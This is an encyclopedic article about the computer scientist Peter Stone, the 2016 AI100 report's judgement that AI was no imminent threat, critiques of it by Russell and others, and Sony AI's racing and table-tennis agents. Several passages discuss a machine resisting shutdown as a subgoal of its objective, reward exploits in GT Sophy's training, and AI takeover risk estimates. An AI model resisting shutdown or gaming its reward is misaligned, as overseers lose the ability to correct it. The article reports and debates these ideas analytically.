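# Peter Stone: the 2016 AI100 report, Sony AI and his views on AI risk

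## Who Peter Stone is and how the 2016 panel was set up

Peter Stone is a computer scientist who studies machines that learn and act on their own. He heads the School of Computing at the University of Texas at Austin and is chief scientist of Sony AI, the Sony group's AI research company. In 2015 and 2016 he chaired the panel that wrote the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford programme, launched in 2014, that publishes an expert assessment of AI about every five years. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), is mostly a forecast of how AI would change life in a North American city. In it, the panel also wrote that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Stone shares authorship of that statement with sixteen other people, and a separate committee had set the panel's question.

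### Research and university posts

Stone earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago and finished a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in 1998. After three years at AT&T Labs, he moved to UT Austin in 2002 and has stayed there. UT Computer Science's *Short Bio* lists honours including the 2007 Computers and Thought Award, given every two years to a leading AI researcher under 35, and the 2024 Allen Newell Award.

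Stone's university posts have changed quickly, and several biographies are out of date. He directed Texas Robotics, the university's robotics programme, for six years, while its core faculty grew from eight to seventeen. He left that post to chair the Department of Computer Science from autumn 2025, as Davidson reported in *Peter Stone to Lead UT Department of Computer Science as Chair* (2025). In February 2026 the university announced a School of Computing combining computer science, information, and statistics and data science, and Stone became special adviser on forming it, according to UT Austin News' *UT launches new school of computing* (2026). By late August he was leading the school, and Işıl Dillig, formerly his vice chair, had taken over the department, as Davidson reported in *Steering the Future of Computer Science* (2026). The UT School of Computing site gives his title as "Head".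 Sony AI's mid-2026 profile page, *Peter Stone*, still listed him as department chair.

Autonomous agents are the common theme of his research. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025), he defined an autonomous agent as software or a robot that can "sense, decide, and act in a closed loop" without human intervention. The loop is closed because each action changes what the agent senses next, and it must then decide again. Stone added that such an agent may have reason to interact with people but should be able to keep going by itself for an extended period. His definition sets no minimum level of intelligence and doesn't specify where the agent's goals come from, so a robot vacuum cleaner arguably meets it.

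Stone regards adaptation, interaction and embodiment as the essential capabilities of these agents, and his three fields correspond to them. Machine learning, in which a program improves with data or experience, deals with adaptation. Stone works mainly on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the agent's behaviour, and over many attempts the agent comes to favour the actions that earn the most total reward. The agent therefore learns to pursue what the formula rewards, which may not be what the designer intended.

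One of Stone's most cited papers is in multiagent systems, the study of how agents that share an environment interact. His co-author Kurt Dresner was stuck at a red light, late for a meeting with Stone, when it occurred to him that self-driving cars could use a junction far more efficiently than traffic signals allow. In their scheme, each approaching car sends a request to a program that manages the junction, to reserve particular patches of road at particular moments. The program grants the request if no earlier reservation covers the same patch at the same moment. Stone told ACM that this got many more cars through in a given time than signals or stop signs did.

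Embodiment means robotics, where Stone's long-running test problem is soccer. He is a past president of the federation that runs RoboCup, an international competition for robots. A soccer robot has to find a moving ball, keep track of its own position, coordinate with teammates and cope with opponents, all in real time and without human control. The game therefore tests every part of the definition above at once. The founders of Kiva Systems, the warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought, say RoboCup helped inspire their designs.

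UT Austin Villa, the team that Stone leads with Joydeep Biswas, came fourth of 22 in the humanoid soccer league in South Korea in July 2026, but it lost days to problems that a human player would barely notice. Irving recounted in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* that the field was larger than the one the team had practised on, which exposed weaknesses in how the robots located themselves and made the ball harder to find. The team also had to borrow a third robot, whose cameras and firmware differed from those of its own two, and spent much of the first two days adapting its software. At indirect free kicks, the robots repeatedly tried to pass when no teammate was on the field.

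RoboCup's stated goal is to build a robot team that can beat a human team by 2050. When ACM asked Stone why he thought this was achievable, he said he was not sure it was and had always seen it as an aspiration. He has often joked that the organisers picked 2050 because most of them would have retired by then. He pointed out that AI forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic: computers took closer to fifty years than the predicted ten to master chess, but beat people at go sooner than many had expected.

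Stone's current interest is in what agents should learn rather than how they learn. He described this shift in a keynote at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which Davidson reported in *Peter Stone Delivers Keynote* (2026).

### Where AI100 came from

AI100 grew out of an earlier study in which Stone also took part. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, commissioned a one-year study of the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. They wanted computer scientists to reflect on what advances in machine intelligence would mean for society, as they explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). People in the field call it the Asilomar study, after the place where the members met for three days to compare their findings. *Reflections and Framing* (2014),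 by Horvitz, describes the three groups they worked in, which covered the near term, the more speculative long-term outcomes, and the legal and ethical problems.

AAAI wanted the members of that study to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI. These included the prospect of machines reaching human-level ability or becoming what researchers now call superhuman AI, which outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks. On the whole, the members doubted that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of machines improving themselves, was coming, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

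AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They include Stone, four future members of his 17-member panel (Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe), and four of the seven people on the committee that would recruit him. A good share of those involved in the 2016 report had therefore already worked through the long-term question once, in a group that ended up fairly comfortable about it, though this does not show that the 2016 conclusion was settled in advance.

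Horvitz thought the questions were too large for a single study, so he proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. The slides for *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) describe an endowment meant to fund the programme for as long as Stanford exists.

The Standing Committee, whose membership rotates, oversees the programme, frames the questions for each report and recruits a new Study Panel to write it. Later panels have answered a fixed list of questions so that readers can compare one report with the next. The third report, published in autumn 2026, had twelve questions, as Smith noted in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). Stone's panel worked from a theme instead of a list, which makes its report harder to compare with later ones.

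Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, was the Standing Committee's first chair and held the post while Stone's panel worked. Stone later joined the committee and was its chair when the second report appeared in September 2021. He helped oversee that report, but a different panel, under a different chair, wrote it. According to AI100, the current chair is Sheila McIlraith, another participant in the Asilomar study. Her University of Toronto biography lists her field as knowledge representation, automated reasoning and machine learning.

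### The panel and its charge

The founders had expected to plan for several years before the first report. Within months of the launch, they saw that AI was entering daily life and drawing public attention too fast to wait that long. The committee shortened the schedule, drew up instructions for the panel in the summer of 2015 and recruited Stone to chair it. The panel started work in mid-autumn and published its report less than a year later, on 1 September 2016.

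Most of the seventeen members were AI researchers. Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics and Julie Shah of MIT build robots, Julia Hirschberg of Columbia works on speech and language, and Kraus and Tambe share Stone's interest in multiagent systems. Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X, the experimental laboratory that began at Google, came from industry. Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT is an economist, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington is a law professor, and AnnaLee Saxenian of Berkeley studies regional economies. No member came from an institute devoted to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, though a few such institutes existed by then.

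In its preface, the Standing Committee called the panel diverse in specialty, region, gender and career stage. But Grosz and Stone (2018) later acknowledged in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the short schedule had left the panel less varied in geography and field than they wanted, and that some readers had noticed. Fourteen of the seventeen members worked at American institutions, with one each from Canada, India and Israel.

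The panel members first held online brainstorming sessions to settle their topics. They drafted the sections in a single day at the AAAI conference in February 2016, revised them over the following months, and met again in July to choose the main messages. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", the panel and the Standing Committee.

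The committee chose to focus on a typical North American city in 2030 because it wanted to see how different uses of AI would affect one another in a real setting. It had also considered commissioning a survey of the whole field, or a close study of one technology or one area such as healthcare. When the report was published, The Daily Texan quoted Grosz on the need to avoid "single-focus isolated topics". The study was limited to North America because the panel did not have time to do justice to the variety of the world's cities.

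Grosz and Stone write that the committee asked the panel to identify likely advances in that setting over fifteen years and their influence on daily life. The panel was then to specify the scientific, engineering, legal and policy work needed to realise those advances, consider how to steer the results to benefit society, and deliberate on the ethical and design problems that would arise.

This gave the panel a lot of freedom. It chose its own eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. For each, it looked back fifteen years and ahead fifteen. It discussed biased policing software and the loss of taxi drivers' jobs, and ended with recommendations to governments. The panel wrote for the general public, industry, governments at every level, and AI researchers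 and their funders. To suit these readers, it organized the report in three layers, from a short executive summary to detailed chapters.

Military uses of AI were outside the report's scope. The Standing Committee said this was because the study focused on city life, not because it wanted to play down the subject, and mentioned "potentially destabilizing developments" in defence. Stone told The Daily Texan that later studies might cover military applications and other regions. The omission is reasonable enough in a forecast of urban life, but it matters more for a statement about threats to humankind, because weapons are an obvious possible source of such threats.

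The charge also contained no question about general-purpose AI, meaning a system that can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. The panel stated that no such system existed and focused on specialised ones. Nobody had asked it to estimate when machines might match or overtake people, to assess existential risk, or to look past 2030. The Asilomar members had faced the first of these questions directly. Stone's panel could still comment on such matters under the heading of ethical and policy challenges, and it did so in a few sentences. But Grosz and Stone wrote that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment from people at the centre of the technology. As a result, the case for worrying about superhuman AI got little space.

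## The 2016 judgement that AI was no imminent threat

In the executive summary of the AI100 report, Stone's panel wrote that it had "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and contrasted this with "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press". The panel did not restrict this finding to general-purpose AI or to the eight areas of city life it had studied, although nearly all its reasons concern what the machines of 2016 could not do.

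### The panel's reasons

The panel's first reason for this judgement was that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and nobody was likely to do so in the near future. It didn't define the phrase, which could cover any machine that kept working towards something for months without anyone renewing the instruction, or only one that had formed its own goals, such as staying in existence. The difference mattered little in 2016 but matters more now.

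The panel also pointed to how people built AI at the time. It knew of no general-purpose AI. Developers made each system for a particular task, and each took years of research and careful construction. If AI is built this way, a program that drives a car brings developers little closer to one that teaches algebra. A machine able to outmanoeuvre people in every area would be further off still, though the panel did not draw that conclusion itself.

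Finally, the panel warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and so hold up work on making it safe and reliable. This is a reason to be careful about tone, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The argument would apply at least as well if AI were very dangerous, because the safety work would then be more urgent.

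Even together, these reasons don't quite support the conclusion. They count against one kind of threat, a machine that turns on people for purposes of its own. But people can do great harm with a machine that has no purposes at all. The panel acknowledged in a general way that people might abuse AI, and military uses were outside its scope. A machine could also do damage while pursuing exactly the goal somebody gave it, and researchers worried about AI had mostly been warning of this. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of more safety research wrote that they did not expect a machine to "wake up" and want people dead, but feared that it would wipe people out as a side effect.

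The finding is also easy to confuse with two other claims in the report. Taken literally, the finding that AI is not an imminent threat describes the situation in 2016. The panel also forecast that machines with lasting goals were unlikely "in the near future". It gave no end date, but the next sentence is about the years to 2030, so the forecast is fairly read as covering the same period. In the overview, the panel contrasted reality with the movies and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The claim that such robots are probably not even possible has no time limit.

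Each claim needs different support. A survey of existing systems is enough for the finding about 2016, while a forecast to 2030 needs some view of how fast the field is moving. To show that superhuman robots are probably impossible, the panel would have needed an argument about the limits of machines in principle, and it gave none. Researchers' failure to build a general-purpose machine in sixty years is weak evidence that nobody ever could.

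### Press reception

The report got wide coverage, including in the New York Times and on the BBC and NPR. Journalists who picked out the finding tended to interpret it by reference to films. GeekWire told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares, "at least for the next 15 years", which turned a statement about 2016 into a 15-year forecast. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* quoted the finding second-hand and slightly wrong, with "humanity" for "humankind", and explained the goals that machines lacked as a robot's concern for its own longevity. Both outlets kept some time limit on the finding, and neither mentioned the suggestion that superhuman robots might be impossible.

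People close to the project gave the finding very different weight. In a December 2016 presentation, Horvitz put it on its own slide under the words "Rise of the Machines". He also listed loss of control of AI systems among the topics in AI100's founding memo, and noted that the Asilomar participants had disagreed about superintelligence. Stone's launch statement, published by Robohub, was about "specialized AI applications" and the economic problems they would bring. Two years later, Grosz and Stone left the finding out when they selected ten of the report's most important messages.

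### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Less than three weeks after the report came out, Oren Etzioni, one of its authors and the head of the Allen Institute for AI at the time, defended a similar position in MIT Technology Review. He had polled fellows of AAAI, researchers whom the association honours for long and significant contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent 193 fellows a single anonymous question on his behalf in March 2016. The question defined superintelligence, following the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it.

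Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected superintelligence within ten years, and 7.5% expected it in ten to twenty-five years. Another 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never". Etzioni treated anything beyond twenty-five years as past the foreseeable horizon, and his article's subtitle claimed that few of the people who should really know thought AI was a threat to humanity.

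Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought this was a clear misreading. They pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Bostrom had done so in a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. By their account, more than half of those who answered Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had answered Etzioni's poll with "more than 25 years", so he was counted among the experts who supposedly saw no danger.

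They objected mainly to the inference that something distant is not a threat. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. They argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also warned about confident experts, noting that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

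Etzioni's response of 2 November 2016 was short and conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said of their remaining differences that "time will tell". He did not address the point about preparing early.

The poll still supports the panel on timing, though less firmly than the percentages suggest. Each fellow picked one answer, and someone who chose "more than 25 years" could have thought an earlier date quite possible. It counts against the panel on whether superhuman machines are possible. Even in this poll, which a panel member had commissioned, three quarters of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence at some point.

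### Russell's criticism of the report

Russell criticised the report in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible* and published in the October 2019 issue of IEEE Spectrum. He quoted the sentence about superhuman robots and wrote that this was the first time, to his knowledge, that serious AI researchers had publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and that they were doing so in a period of extremely rapid progress. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

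He complained that the report offered "no arguments or evidence whatever" for the claim, and doubted that any could exist, since they would have to show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected that researchers were being tribal, defending AI together because they felt it was under attack. He found the claim an odd defence, because it amounts to saying that the field will never reach its own goals. He also wrote that nobody can insure against a catastrophe by betting that human ingenuity will fail.

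In the rest of the article, he explains why he thought the mistake was dangerous. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective, which it pursues as well as it can. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave things out, and a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice whatever was left out. It will also resist being switched off, even without any instinct for survival, because it can't achieve its objective when it's off. If this is right, the panel's first reason is much weaker, because a machine with an ordinary assigned goal would have self-preservation as a subgoal and could be dangerous without any "intent" of its own.

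The article names two members of Stone's panel, Rodney Brooks and Etzioni. Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that it might well understand, but nothing in its goals would make it care. Etzioni had complained that pessimists overlook the benefits of AI. Russell thought this was backwards because unmanaged risks destroy benefits, as when several countries gave up nuclear power, or planned to, after Chernobyl and other accidents. The same reply works against the panel's argument about fear. Russell thought a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail.

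Russell overstates the panel's wording when he says it called superhuman AI impossible. The panel wrote "probably", which he quotes but leaves out when he restates the claim. It also wrote about a "race" of "robots" and mentioned the movies, so a reader could take it to be denying that there will be a population of humanoid machines with a will of their own. Someone can doubt that and still accept that software might one day out-think people.

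This defence is only partly convincing. If software could outperform people at most intellectual tasks, superhuman robots might be expensive or slow to arrive, but it is hard to see why they would be impossible. The panel did discuss the high cost of reliable mechanical parts, but only as a limit on what companies could sell in the foreseeable future. So the sentence implies serious doubt about superhuman AI in general, unless the panel worded it loosely, which is quite likely in a passage meant to reassure readers. Either way, Russell is right that no argument supports it. His criticism doesn't apply to the finding about 2016, which he never quotes.

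The panel seems never to have answered him as a body. The nearest thing to a reply is the article that Grosz and Stone had published ten months earlier. They wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". People assume, for example, that if AI can help to drive a car it should be able to fold laundry, but the two jobs need very different algorithms. They also described generalized intelligence as "much further from realization" than specialised systems. The claim that it is further off is more defensible than the 2016 doubt about whether it is possible.

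### The AI100 reports of 2021 and 2026

The next panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, had to answer a question about AI's major risks, which Stone's panel had not been asked. It was one of 14 questions, according to Stanford HAI. Littman's panel answered mainly with harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, discrimination in medicine, and misplaced faith in AI as a cure for social problems. Littman said that the field was "coming to grips with the societal impact of this technology". These harms differ from the danger Stone's panel had dismissed, and the new answer left the 2016 finding largely unchanged.

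Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve for the third report, from November 2026. Smith lists among its takeaways that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Stone's panel had used films and novels as the standard example of what not to worry about, so this comes close to directly correcting the 2016 report, even if Wooldridge's panel did not intend to.

This still falls short of the opposite finding, because the takeaway doesn't identify the risks and none of the twelve calls AI an imminent threat to humankind. Other takeaways are more concrete, and the dangers they describe don't require a robot with a will of its own. One describes cybersecurity as an area in which powerful AI systems might cause real-world harm, and another describes military AI as a transformative force in active conflicts. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) adds that,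 according to the panel, AI systems have already found serious security flaws in code.

### The premises in late 2026

The premise that no general-purpose AI exists is now completely false. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Wooldridge said that powerful general-purpose tools have gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" since 2021. The claim that every application takes years of special construction is also no longer true. One model can now write software, draft a contract and work on a mathematical proof, and a user can give it a new kind of task by describing it in a paragraph. Building the underlying model still takes enormous effort, but developers no longer have to repeat that effort for each use.

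The premise about goals is harder to judge. General-purpose models now work as agents, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes agents handling longer multi-step tasks with less human oversight. If having "self-sustaining long-term goals" only means that a machine keeps going without new instructions, these systems are part of the way there, although a day is hardly long-term. The premise may still hold if the phrase means goals that the machine forms for itself and keeps beyond any task. But if Russell is right about subgoals, the first meaning is the one that matters for judging the danger.

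The panel worried that fear of AI would slow its development or drive it underground, but that has not happened, at least not in the form the panel described. Smith's takeaways include unprecedented investment and the concentration of frontier development among a few American and Chinese actors. Public hostility has grown, and Constantin notes that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Some of the pressure to slow down now comes from inside the field, which the panel did not foresee. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Many researchers evidently no longer share the panel's assumption that slowing AI would hurt safety work.

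The finding was still reasonable for its time. In 2016 hardly anyone with relevant knowledge thought AI was an imminent threat, even among the people most worried about it. Two writers published by the World Economic Forum in 2014 said they expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, and wanted research to start early because it would take decades. Neither Bostrom nor Russell claimed that such machines were close. The panel was right on this point, but its serious opponents did not dispute it. Its weakness was that it answered the newspapers without addressing those opponents' argument that a distant danger can need early work. Russell later illustrated that argument with an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, saying nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution.

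The judgement holds up much less well as a forecast to 2030, which has just over three years to run. It rested on a picture of AI as a collection of separate, hand-built tools, which was out of date in less than a decade. The conclusion could still turn out true for other reasons. The claim is hard to score, however, because a threat can be real without being carried out, so humanity's survival to 2030 would not by itself show that the panel was right.

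The agreement on timing has clearly gone. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Franzen is unconvinced, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. In 2016 the sceptics could cite a poll in which no respondent expected superintelligence within ten years. Those ten years ended in March 2026, and some of the people building the systems now give short timelines.

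## Research leadership at Sony AI

Stone was already working in industry when he chaired the panel, though not at any of the companies that now give such short timelines. In September 2015 he founded a start-up, Cogitai, with Mark Ring and Satinder Singh Baveja, who also specialized in reinforcement learning. Ring was chief executive, and Stone was president and chief operating officer. In May 2016 Sony announced that it had invested in Cogitai and would develop new AI technology with it (Sony, 2016).

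Cogitai aimed to build machines that keep learning from experience and show "flexible competence" in many kinds of task, which is close to general-purpose AI. While Stone was chairing the panel that wrote that no such AI existed, he was also helping to run Cogitai, which hoped to get at least part of the way there. The two roles don't conflict, but his work at Cogitai suggests he took the goal seriously.

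### Posts at Sony

Sony (2019) announced its AI division in November 2019, with Hiroaki Kitano, the founding president of RoboCup, as global head and Stone as head of the American site. Carlson reported in *UT professor to lead new Sony AI division* that Stone expected to have about 13 researchers, scattered around the country at first. They were to work on reinforcement learning, starting with games. The division's other initial projects were in imaging and sensing, and in gastronomy, where Sony hoped AI could give chefs ideas for recipes. Sony AI became a subsidiary on 1 April 2020, and by February 2021 Stone's title was executive director of Sony AI America, according to Sony AI (2021).

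On 30 July 2024 Sony AI (2024) named Stone chief scientist and made him and Pete Wurman deputy presidents. Wurman, a co-founder of Kiva Systems, had led Sony AI's racing project. UT Austin's *Building Industry Bridges* therefore gave Stone's second title correctly. By 2026 Sony AI listed Wurman as deputy president and Stone only as chief scientist. Stone seems to have given up or lost the second title in between, and Sony does not appear to have explained why.

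As chief scientist, Stone guides key projects, supports and mentors researchers, connects the main projects, and is supposed to keep ethics in view. Sony AI assigned the stronger powers, shaping technical direction and setting project goals, to the two deputy presidents. It mentioned no control over budgets or product launches in either job. Michael Spranger is president of Sony AI, and each large project has its own leader. Stone is also an executive director of the parent company, which Sony Research's *Pioneering the Future of Creation* dates to 2023. Tsuyoshi Kodera is president of that company, and Spranger ranks above Stone there too.

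When Stone took the Sony AI post in 2019, he called the university his "home base", and he kept teaching and running his research group there. Don Fussell, then chair of the computer science department, thought such double appointments protected both universities and companies. He described companies hiring the leading researchers outright as "eating their seed corn", because nobody would be left to train the next generation.

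### Gran Turismo Sophy

The American team's best-known result is an agent that plays Gran Turismo, a PlayStation racing game with unusually realistic physics. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), published in Nature, describes the agent. Wurman managed the project and six others led the research and development. Stone, one of 27 authors, provided "executive support and technical and research advice".

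Ten times a second, GT Sophy, as the team called it, received numbers from the game rather than the picture on the screen. Some gave its own car's speed and acceleration, the load on each tyre and how far the tyres were slipping. Others gave the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, including those behind, which a human driver can see only by using mirrors or looking round. The road ahead was represented by 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line, spaced to cover about the next six seconds of driving.

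The agent output two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and the other for the accelerator if positive or the brake if negative. It could not change gear or adjust the traction control, as human players can, but it reacted in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 often quoted for professional athletes. To check how much this speed mattered, the team retrained it with artificial delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and it still set superhuman lap times. But the test used a car alone on one track, so it doesn't show how much quick reactions helped in traffic.

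Training used two neural networks. The "actor" chose the steering and speed. The "critic" estimated how much reward would follow from each possible action, and the actor learned to prefer actions that the critic rated highly. The quantity to estimate was a discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …, with γ = 0.9896

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward a tenth of a second later, and so on. With this value of γ, a reward one second away counts for about 90% of an immediate one, and a reward 6.6 seconds away counts for half. The critic predicted a spread of possible totals, represented by 32 values, while the standard method predicts only the average. Without that change, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap on Lago Maggiore, one of the three tracks.

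The game runs only in real time, so the team sped up learning by using 10 to 20 PlayStations, each with up to 20 cars. GT Sophy could get round a track within hours and was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference database within a day or two. It needed at least nine more days, and over 45,000 hours of driving in total, to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times.

Racing against people was harder to learn. An agent that had only raced copies of itself would run into the back of a human's car if the human braked slightly early into a corner. The team therefore added older versions of the agent and the game's slower built-in drivers as opponents. A retired competitive player picked out situations that might decide a race, and the researchers set these up repeatedly with small variations. One was the slipstream pass, in which a driver uses the reduced air resistance behind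 another car to overtake it. The chance to do this may not come up even once in a normal race.

### Rewarding speed and punishing unfair driving

The reward was a weighted sum, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand for each track. Its main term was the distance gained along the centre line since the last step. The team gave no reward for distance while the car was off the course, and subtracted penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and, on two of the tracks, sliding.

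Rewarding the agent only for progress did not teach it to race. It learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough and collect its reward without risking a crash. So the team added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground. Without the equal penalty, an agent could have earned points indefinitely by repeatedly letting a car past and overtaking it.

Sportsmanship was the hardest part. In racing, human stewards judge whether a collision deserves a penalty, and much depends on context. The game signalled when cars touched but not who was to blame. The researchers first tried to assign blame by formula, but the more accurate they tried to make it, the worse it worked in practice, and stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the researchers penalised the agents for any collision, whoever caused it. They added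 a further penalty for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in velocity.

On the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, raising the general collision penalty made the agent timid. The team instead added a penalty for contact it considered unsporting, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. When the researchers removed collision penalties in later tests, the agent became notably more aggressive.

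This is a small, harmless example of the problem that Russell described, in which a machine pursues its objective to the detriment of whatever the objective leaves out. The developers could fix it because mistakes did little harm, so they could run the race again and have experienced drivers tell them what was wrong.

### Two matches and what followed

On 2 July 2021 GT Sophy beat three leading players in solo time trials by about 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. In the team event that followed, four copies of it lost 86–70 to four of the world's best players, who were all Japanese because of pandemic travel limits. The researchers then enlarged the networks, changed some of the rewards and improved the practice opponents. GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October 104–52 and took first place in all three races. In the final race, its leading car collided with a human driver at the first chicane, slid off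 the track and fell to last place, but still won.

GT Sophy was weaker at strategy. It took the first chance to pass on a straight even when the other driver had room to pass back. It also tried to overtake opponents who were about to slow down for a penalty. The discounting may be part of the reason, since the agent gave very little weight to a gain half a minute away. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee found the work sound and the results impressive but doubted that they were important, general or new enough for *Nature*.

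Five years on, GT Sophy matters mainly as a game feature and a source of methods. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec II Revealed* (2023) reported that players got a limited test in February 2023 and a permanent mode that November. By then the aim had shifted from superhuman speed towards more human-like driving. Polyphony Digital's *'Gran Turismo Sophy 2.0' Now Available in Gran Turismo 7* lists 340 cars and nine tracks for the permanent version, up from four of each. In March 2025, version 2.1 began letting players race against it in events they designed, according to Sony AI (2025). Version 3.0 came in December 2025 as part of a $29.99 add-on, according to PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4*.

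Stone also stayed involved in the research. Sony AI lists him as a co-author of papers on racing agents that use vision and no longer need exact positions from the game, and of a 2025 paper on automating the design of the reward function.

### Ace, the table-tennis robot

Sony AI's main robotics result is Ace, a robot arm that plays table tennis. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues), published in Nature in April 2026, describes it. Spranger started the project in 2020 and recruited Peter Dürr, the paper's first author, to lead it. Stone is 48th of the 49 authors, listed alongside the company's other senior figures.

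Nine cameras locate the ball, and three other systems measure its spin with sensors that register only changes in light. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that Ace responds in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player. Ace learned its rally strokes through reinforcement learning in simulation, with no further training on the real machine. The method borrows an idea from GT Sophy. During training, the critic receives the exact state of the simulated ball, while the actor receives only the imperfect readings that real sensors would supply. The critic isn't needed in a match, so the robot can benefit in training from perfect information that it won't have in play. Dürr said he hadn't thought this would work on a physical system.

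In the April 2025 matches that the Nature paper covers, Ace won three of five against elite players, meaning people with more than ten years' experience who train about 20 hours a week. It won seven of the 13 games, according to Notebookcheck. It lost both matches against professionals, winning one game. In December it beat two more elite players and one of two professionals, according to Sony AI (2026).

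Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers a longer series of matches between Ace and eight professionals from February to April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of them. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Its record against men was mixed, with wins in every match against Okano, half against Igarashi, a third against Ryuzaki and none against Ono, whose best world ranking was the lowest of the four.

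Each of these figures comes from a handful of matches, and five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires. No opponent had played Ace before, so none had time to study its habits, while the team had retrained Ace on shots from earlier matches. Sony AI's claim that Ace consistently outperforms professionals is therefore too strong, at least for men. Hirano estimated that it might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

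Stone said that most of the robot's learning concerned the skill of hitting the ball, that its tactics and strategy could improve, and that some people were still better. He also called it the first AI system to "perceive, reason, and act effectively" in complex, fast-changing real-world environments, though driverless taxis arguably do that in city traffic already. The narrower claim that it plays a common physical sport at an expert level is easier to defend.

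### Fairness research

In November 2025 Sony AI released a collection of images of people for testing whether computer-vision systems work equally well for different groups. It described the collection as the first of its kind to be public, globally diverse and based on consent. Consent matters because a fairness test is hard to defend if it uses people's faces without their permission.

Alice Xiang, Sony's global head of AI ethics, leads the company's research in this area. Stone's job description includes a general duty towards ethics, but Sony AI lists no 2025 paper by him on this dataset, so he should not get credit for it.

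### A different agenda from the largest laboratories

Sony AI mostly starts from a task, often one close to Sony's business in games, film, music or image sensors, and trains an agent for it. The laboratories that build the largest general-purpose models instead train one system on a vast range of material and put it to many uses. The network that controls Ace's strokes is also far smaller than a large language model. It has about 4.5 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training, while large language models have billions or more.

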